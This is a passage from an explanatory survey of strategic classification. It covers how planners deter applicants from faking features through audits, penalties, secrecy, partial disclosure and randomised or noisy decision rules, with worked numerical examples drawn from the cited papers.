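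Some features cannot be studied with a trial. For example, an agency could not pay doctors to invent diagnoses to see how many they would add. It would have to rely on surveys, the prices that coaches and consultants charge, or what happened after earlier rule changes, as in Denmark. These sources will usually leave a wide range of possible costs, and a planner who treats the middle of that range as the known cost takes the risk that Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld describe.

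## Audits, secrecy and randomness

A planner who cannot estimate the cost of faking may still be able to make faking less profitable. Without changing the score itself, the planner can check reports and penalise false ones, keep the rule secret, or add randomness to its decisions.

### How often to check

Suppose a prize is worth 1, a lie costs k to prepare, and the planner checks a report with probability p. If a check exposes the lie, the participant loses the prize and pays a fine F. The lie brings (1 − p) − pF − k on average, so nobody gains by telling it if

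p ≥ (1 − k)/(1 + F).

The table applies this to people in the running example who could fake a score of 0.6 to reach the naive cutoff.

| Natural score | Cost of faking 0.6 | Checks needed with no fine | With a fine of 1 | With a fine of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 30% | 12% |
| Just below 0.6 | Almost 0 | Almost 100% | Almost 50% | Almost 20% |

Small lies need the most checking because they are the easiest to prepare. If losing the prize is the only penalty, the planner has to check almost everyone who reports 0.6.

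The planner can check higher scores less often, since they cost more to fake. With a fine of 1, an audit rate of 50% at a score of 0.6, falling evenly to zero at 0.85, deters all faking. The right people win, and the surplus is the full 0.08. The planner checks 6.25% of the population. The graded lottery also keeps everyone honest and needs no checks, but it yields 0.0026 less, so audits are better only if each costs less than about 0.042. With a fine of 4, the planner checks 2.5% of the population, and that limit rises to about 0.104.

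Halving all these audit rates would not reduce the number of audits. With a fine of 1, everyone between 0.475 and 0.6 would then fake a score of 0.6, and the extra reports to check at that score would exactly offset the lower rates. The surplus would fall to 0.0741.

The full rates are hard to maintain for a different reason. When they work, no audit finds a lie, so the planner will be tempted to stop paying for audits.

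Audits also catch only false records. An audit would find that the heart patient has the catheter, and a Medicare insurer that searches charts for untreated conditions can prove that the patients have them.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) extends the calculation to several features. To deter faking, the chance of detection multiplied by everything the participant loses when caught must be at least as large as the *rent*, which is what the participant saves by faking instead of taking the best honest option. In the paper's example, a loan applicant can earn a credential for 0.6, inflate her income for 0.3 or overstate her assets for 0.2. If caught, she loses 2, half from losing the loan and half from a penalty. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, overstating assets costs her 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 on average, so she does that. If it detects 40%, the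 same lie costs 1.0, so she earns the credential instead. A detection rate of 20% would be enough. If the credential cost more than the loan was worth, audits would only make her give up on the loan.

A planner who can audit a feature may be able to keep it at full weight instead of reducing its weight or dropping it. Auditing is most valuable when the feature is informative, easy to fake and limited in range, because the planner then can't counter faking by raising the cutoff.

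### False accusations

An audit can also wrongly flag an honest applicant. Suppose checking at intensity p catches a faker with probability p and flags an honest applicant with probability p/4. Faking costs 0.2, and anyone the planner flags loses 5 in total. An intensity of 16% deters all faking but also flags 4% of honest applicants. Checking more than this only flags more honest applicants. Above 80%, honest applicants expect to lose more than they gain, so they stop applying.

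The planner could deter the same lies by doubling the detection rate and halving the penalty. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that an organisation that ignores the harm to people it falsely accuses will choose the harshest penalty allowed and very few checks, because checks cost money. But if the harm of a false accusation grows with the square of the penalty, doubling the penalty and halving the checks halves the number of false accusations and quadruples the harm of each, so the total harm doubles. A planner who counts this harm will choose a milder penalty and check more often. In their model, the best penalty does not depend on how profitable faking is, so the planner should respond to more profitable lies with more checks.

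Penalties can also be too weak. If the German court was right that exaggerating a patient's illness had not been a crime, more inspections alone would have deterred few doctors.

Participants differ in how much they stand to lose if caught, so a single audit rate deters only those with the most to lose. Auditing enough to deter the rest may cost more than it is worth, so the fact that some participants still fake their features does not prove that the audits have failed.

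### Choosing whom to audit

Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, study an agency that can check only a fixed number of reports. Their examples include services for homeless people, where the agency knows some features from government records and has to ask about others, such as drug use. Lying costs nothing to prepare. With a fine of c, a lie that turns a rejection into a prize gains

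1 − (1 + c) × (probability of an audit).

The agency wants to minimize the most that any participant can gain by misreporting. If it has no audits and lying has no downside for participants, it can keep everyone honest only by ignoring the self-reported features.

Estornell and colleagues prove that if everyone above a threshold gets the prize, the agency should give every suspicious report the same chance of an audit. A report is suspicious if it wins but another person with the same known features could truthfully have given losing answers. Equal chances are best because all winning lies are worth the same to the liar. If the agency audited some suspicious reports less often, liars would submit those instead.

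The hard part is deciding which reports are suspicious. The agency must work out whether any possible set of true answers, combined with what it already knows, would have lost. This is NP-hard in general, but if the agency can do it quickly, it can also find the best audit policy quickly.

With a fixed number of places, choosing the best audits is NP-hard, even with four applicants and even when suspicious reports are easy to recognise. The agency can still do fairly well by auditing each winner with probability B/k, where k is the number of places and B is the number of audits it can run. The largest gain from lying then exceeds the lowest achievable by at most 1 − (1 + c)B/k, where c is the fine, or by nothing if that number is negative. With 100 places and 20 audits, nobody gains by lying if the fine is 4, but a liar could gain up to 0.6 if the fine is 1.

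Checking whether a policy keeps people honest can be harder than choosing the policy. A liar's chance of being audited depends on how many other reports look suspicious. Calculating this chance exactly can require counting all the solutions to a hard problem, even with only two applicants. In practice, the agency can estimate it well by simulating many sets of applicants.

A more practical weakness of the guarantee for thresholds is that it considers only one liar at a time. Suppose 20 honest winners look suspicious, the agency can afford five audits, and the fine is 4. A single liar faces a 24% chance of an audit and loses by lying. If 80 other people lie too, the chance falls to about 5%, and each liar gains about 0.75. A budget large enough to deter lying when everyone else is honest may therefore be far too small once lying is common, as it was in Colombia.

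Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find a similar difficulty when the planner chooses which features to audit. To deter someone who could fake either of two features, the planner has to audit both. With a fixed number of inspections, choosing the features to audit so that the most people are deterred is NP-hard. If the planner can buy as many inspections as it wants at a fixed price, an efficient algorithm finds the best allocation, at least when the planner counts only the faking it deters.

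### Checking before the award

*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) examines how much checking is worth paying for. A planner has one good to give away, such as a new hospital that several towns want. Each town knows how valuable the hospital would be there, but the planner does not. There is no penalty for lying itself, so the worst that can happen to a town that lies is not getting the hospital. Before deciding, the planner can pay to learn how valuable the hospital would really be to any town.

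Take two towns whose values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and a checking cost of 0.08. The planner can reach the best rule by improving a simple one in steps:

1. Always check the town with the higher claim and give it the hospital if the claim is true. Nobody gains by lying, but the planner pays for every check.
2. If both claims are below 0.08, don't check, since a check would cost more than the hospital could be worth. Build no hospital in that case.
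3. Building it somewhere is better than not building it, so give it to one of the two towns anyway.
4. Always choose the same town in that case, say Town A. Town A now gets the hospital whenever Town B claims less than 0.08, whatever Town A reports. The planner therefore has no reason to check Town A unless Town B's claim is higher than that.
5. Raise the level that Town B's claim must reach before the planner checks anyone.

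The result is a *favoured-agent mechanism*. Town A gets the hospital without a check unless Town B's claim is high enough. If it is, the planner checks the town with the higher claim and builds the hospital there if the claim is true.

To find the right level, compare the planner's options when Town B claims t*. Giving the hospital to Town A unchecked brings A's average value, E(t). Checking the higher claim brings E[max(t, t*)] minus the checking cost κ. The best level makes these equal:

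E(t) = E[max(t, t*)] − κ.

With evenly spread values, t* is √(2κ), or 0.4 here.

| Rule | How often the planner checks | Planner's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | Never | 0.500 |
| Always check the higher claim | 100% | 0.587 |
| Favour Town A unless B claims at least 0.08 | 92% | 0.593 |
| Favour Town A unless B claims at least 0.4 | 60% | 0.608 |
| Full information, for comparison | Never | 0.667 |

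Town B can't gain by exaggerating, because the planner checks its claim whenever it is high enough to win. Town A's report matters only when Town B's claim is high, and the planner then checks Town A's claim too if it wins. Each town therefore does best by telling the truth whatever the other reports. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that no other kind of rule does better. Essentially the only other way to do as well is to choose at random between equally good favoured-agent mechanisms.

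The planner loses 0.059 compared with full information, and 0.048 of that is the cost of checking. The rest comes from giving the hospital to Town A when Town B would have been slightly better. If checking costs differ between towns, the hospital can also go to the wrong town because the better one is more expensive to check.

Favouring one of two identical towns is arbitrary, so the planner can toss a coin beforehand to decide which. If the towns differ, it should favour the one that is more expensive to check, more likely to have a high value or more predictable. This could reward a town for making itself hard to inspect, but the model excludes that possibility by treating checking costs as fixed. In one of the paper's examples, though, the favoured participant wins only slightly more than 1% of the time. The rival's claim is nearly always above the threshold, and the favoured participant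 is then too expensive to check, so it loses even if its own value is higher.

### Checking after the award

Sometimes the planner learns the truth only after a new employee has started work or a charity has spent its grant. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies this case. The planner can then destroy part of what the winner gained, for example by dismissing the employee or barring the charity from future grants, but cannot impose any further punishment.

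Suppose the prize goes to whoever claims the highest value. An applicant with a low value has almost no chance of winning if they tell the truth. Claiming the maximum gives them a real chance, even if they later lose most of the prize. Applicants with higher values then have to exaggerate too. Everybody ends up claiming the maximum, and the planner in effect chooses at random.

To keep applicants honest, the planner has to limit how much a high claim helps. If the planner can destroy a share c of the prize's value, the lowest chance of winning that any applicant has must be at least 1 − c times the highest. When c is three-quarters, the lowest chance must be at least a quarter of the highest.

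The best rule depends on the number of applicants. Take values evenly spread between 0 and 1, with c still at three-quarters:

- With two applicants, the planner accepts claims only between about 0.44 and 0.78 and treats anything outside that range as the nearest limit. The higher claim wins, and a coin decides ties. The winner's average value is 0.650.
- With three applicants, everyone who claims a value above two-thirds goes on a shortlist, and each of the others has a 7.3% chance of joining it. The planner picks a winner at random from the shortlist, or from everybody if the list is empty. Someone with a high value wins 67% of the time and someone with a low value 17% of the time. The winner's average value is 0.667.

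An earlier version of the paper, *Mechanism Design with Ex-Post Verification and Limited Punishments* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2014), derives a ceiling on the planner's payoff that holds for any number of applicants. In this example, three applicants are enough to reach the ceiling, so a planner with 100 applications could discard 97 at random and lose nothing. With full information, the best of 100 applicants would be worth 0.99 on average.

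The ceiling is 1/(1 + √(1 − c)) in this example, so it depends on how much of the prize the planner can take back.

| Share of the prize's value the planner can destroy | Ceiling on the winner's average value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.500 |
| 50% | 0.586 |
| 75% | 0.667 |
| 90% | 0.760 |
| 99% | 0.909 |

The last few percentage points of enforcement matter a lot but are hard to achieve. The winner enjoys the prize until the planner acts, a court may side with the winner, and some prizes, such as a transplanted liver, can't be taken back at all.

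The model assumes that the planner never mistakes an honest claim for a lie. But a student who expected to do well and then failed would look the same as one who lied. If the college withdraws scholarships from both, it punishes bad luck and may deter honest applicants who are unsure of themselves.

### Hiding the rule

If participants don't know what the planner rewards, they can't easily fake it. In Kenya, disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. But participants may try to work out a secret rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair et al., 2021) studies a planner who uses a rule designed to withstand faking and keeps it secret, while participants estimate the rule from what happened to other people. The *price of opacity* is the planner's error rate when the rule is secret minus its error rate when the same rule is disclosed.

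In the running example, a tiny misunderstanding can do a lot of harm. Suppose the planner uses the moved cutoff of 0.85 but participants believe it is 0.84. Everyone between 0.6 and 0.84 fakes a score of 0.84 and fails. All the deserving people who needed to fake, a quarter of the population, lose their prizes.

| Actual cutoff | What participants believe | Surplus if disclosed | Surplus if hidden |
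|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.04875 |
| 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.07995 |
| 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.04875 | 0.08 |
| 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.04875 | 0.0512 |

Secrecy can help with the naive cutoff, where faking is bad for the planner, but it can badly damage the moved cutoff, which only works if deserving people fake by the right amount. A planner should therefore be wary of keeping a raised cutoff secret.

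Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy increases the planner's error if the share of people whose result it changes, E, is more than twice the disclosed rule's error rate, e. The disclosed rule is wrong about a share e of people, so secrecy can correct the results of at most that share. The remaining changes, which affect a share of at least E − e, make correct results wrong. The error rate therefore rises by at least (E − e) − e = E − 2e.

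One experiment tested the effect of secrecy using 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper and simulated applicants who each learned the rule from a sample of earlier decisions. When the samples were small, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points, and roughly half of the deserving applicants whom the disclosed rule would have accepted were rejected. Even with samples of 4,096, secrecy raised the error rate by about 4 points.

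Secrecy also favours people whose contacts give them useful information. In one simulation, applicants learned from their actual contacts on the site. One woman would have been accepted with her real features, but most of her contacts had been refused loans. She changed her features because of what she saw and was refused too.

The simulated applicants mostly aim for the rule they have estimated, without allowing for their own mistakes. Real people who know they are guessing might exaggerate a little more to be safe, and the table suggests that overshooting the moved cutoff does far less damage than falling short of it. The simulation also used Prosper's risk scores to decide who deserved a loan, rather than whether they repaid. The simulation is good evidence that secrecy can backfire, but the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

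Rules also leak. Colombian officials received the poverty formula in a pamphlet, and a campaign called OpenSCHUFA collected data from the public to reconstruct Germany's main credit score. A leak usually reaches some people before others, giving them an advantage in gaming the rule that full disclosure would have avoided.

Participants respond to the audit rate they expect, which limits what a planner can gain by hiding how often it checks reports. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti point out that if participants underestimate the rate, the audits deter less misreporting than they would if the planner announced it.

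#### Partial disclosure and explanations

A planner can also publish part of a rule. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that include a fairness constraint, such as equal acceptance rates for two groups. If the planner announces the constraint, the better-off group may exploit it and widen the gap it was meant to close. If the planner hides it, qualified people may adapt to the wrong criteria and miss out. The paper proposes publishing a list of possible constraints without revealing which one applies.

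Applicants first treat every constraint on the list as equally likely, then revise their beliefs after each decision. In experiments on real and synthetic data, this method produced smaller gaps between groups and accepted more qualified people than either full secrecy or full disclosure. But the applicants' beliefs eventually converge on the true constraint, so the method mostly delays disclosure. It also needs people who apply repeatedly, so it doesn't suit settings such as high school choice, where a family has no earlier rounds to learn from.

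People who receive a score also have a claim to an explanation, because without one they may never discover that the planner relied on a mistaken record. Ghalme and colleagues mention the public debate over whether people have a legal or ethical right to understand such decisions, and their results suggest that such a right need not conflict with the planner's interests. A planner whose rule anticipates faking may become more accurate by explaining the rule. The conflict is greater for a planner that uses a naive rule and depends on people not knowing it.

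An explanation does not have to include the whole formula. A lender could tell a rejected applicant which records counted most against her and let her correct them. This would only partly protect the formula, because applicants could compare their explanations.

### Blurring the score

A planner can publish everything about its rule and still leave the result partly to chance, as in the lotteries discussed earlier. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) shows that the most accurate randomised rule is sometimes more accurate than the most accurate fixed one. It is never less accurate, because a fixed rule is a randomised rule whose probabilities are all 0 or 1.

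Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, judge rules by *efficiency*, which is accuracy minus what qualified people spend on faking. In the running example, the moved cutoff has an efficiency of 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. The graded lottery makes some mistakes but involves no faking, so its efficiency equals its accuracy, 0.9375. Braverman and Garg prove that nobody fakes under the most efficient rule if one large fake never costs more than several small ones that add up to it.

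A planner who runs a lottery will be tempted to ignore the draw once everyone has reported honestly. Braverman and Garg prove that every randomised rule that is more accurate than every fixed rule creates this temptation. The temptation is stronger when many colleges compete, because each college has little effect on how applicants behave and gains by using the honest scores fully.

They suggest adding noise to the score instead of to the decision. Suppose a separate body collects the scores in the running example and adds a random error to each, evenly spread between −0.125 and 0.125. The planner sees only the blurred score and accepts everyone at 0.6 or above. Everyone's chance of passing is the same as in the graded lottery, so nobody gains by faking. But the planner now has no reason to break its promise, because people with a blurred score of 0.6 have an average natural score of 0.6.

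Noise can make decisions more accurate when people differ in how easily they fake their scores. Suppose half the population in the running example never fakes. The planner is then right 87.5% of the time with the best sharp cutoff and 93.75% of the time with the blurred score, which also gives both groups the same chances. If everyone reported honestly whatever the rule, noise could only make decisions worse.

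Braverman and Garg construct similar examples with a majority and a minority who are equally qualified but have different faking costs. The planner sets a sharp cutoff to suit the majority and therefore makes more mistakes about the minority, whether the minority finds faking harder or easier. Adding the right amount of noise makes the two groups' error rates equal, and in some of their examples it also improves overall accuracy.

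The planner still needs to know roughly how much effort or money faking takes, because too little noise leaves people with a reason to fake and too much discards useful information. The method also fails if people can try again, as with a test they can retake. Each attempt brings a new random error, so someone who can make many attempts will eventually get an error in their favor. To prevent this, the separate body would have to apply the same error to all of a person's attempts.

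Adding noise to scores does not remove the objection that equals should be treated equally. Braverman and Garg note that the law may require the same outcome for applicants with identical features. When a planner blurs scores, two people with the same natural score can get different results. The planner can say that it treats everyone with the same blurred score alike, but the person who loses may see little difference between this and an open lottery.

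### Random rules over repeated decisions

A planner that is still learning can also use chance by drawing a new rule at random for each participant. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) study this in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* for participants who can move between linked sets of features, as in the manipulation graphs described earlier.

The planner can reveal the rule it has drawn before the participant responds, or keep it hidden and announce only the odds. Revealing it is better for learning, because the planner's average regret can then shrink to zero. If the planner hides the draw, its total regret may grow in proportion to the number of participants, in which case its decisions never become as good on average as those of the best fixed rule. In Braverman and Garg's lotteries, by contrast, participants must not know the result before they report, because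 the uncertainty stops them from faking.

Suppose one of n candidate rules is perfect and the planner will meet T participants. Hutton and colleagues' algorithm works as follows:

1. With a small probability of about √(log n / T), announce that everyone will be accepted. Nobody then has a reason to fake, so the planner sees the participant's true features. Once it learns whether that participant was deserving, it discards every candidate rule that would have made a mistake.
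2. Otherwise, announce one of the remaining rules at random and apply it.

With 1,000 candidate rules and 10,000 participants, the planner would accept everyone in about 2.6% of rounds. The expected number of mistakes grows roughly with √(T log n), where T is the number of participants and n is the number of candidate rules. Over short periods, this can be lower than the maximum number of mistakes guaranteed by the best known methods that don't use randomness.

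The advantage disappears over long periods. Hutton and colleagues prove that, with enough participants, some cases force any algorithm to make about as many mistakes as the known lower bound for methods without randomness. That number grows with the complexity of the candidate rules and the number of links in the graph.

Randomness helps more when no candidate rule is perfect. Another of their algorithms then has total regret of order √(T log n), the same rate a planner could achieve if nobody faked. The best earlier result was close to T^(3/4). To achieve the new rate, the planner must sometimes use rules outside the candidates, such as accepting everyone.

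These results assume that the planner knows which feature changes are possible. Two identical applicants may also face different rules on the same day, and one may get in only because the planner was collecting data. An online lender could accept a few bad loans in order to learn, but a school with a fixed number of seats could not accept everyone even once.
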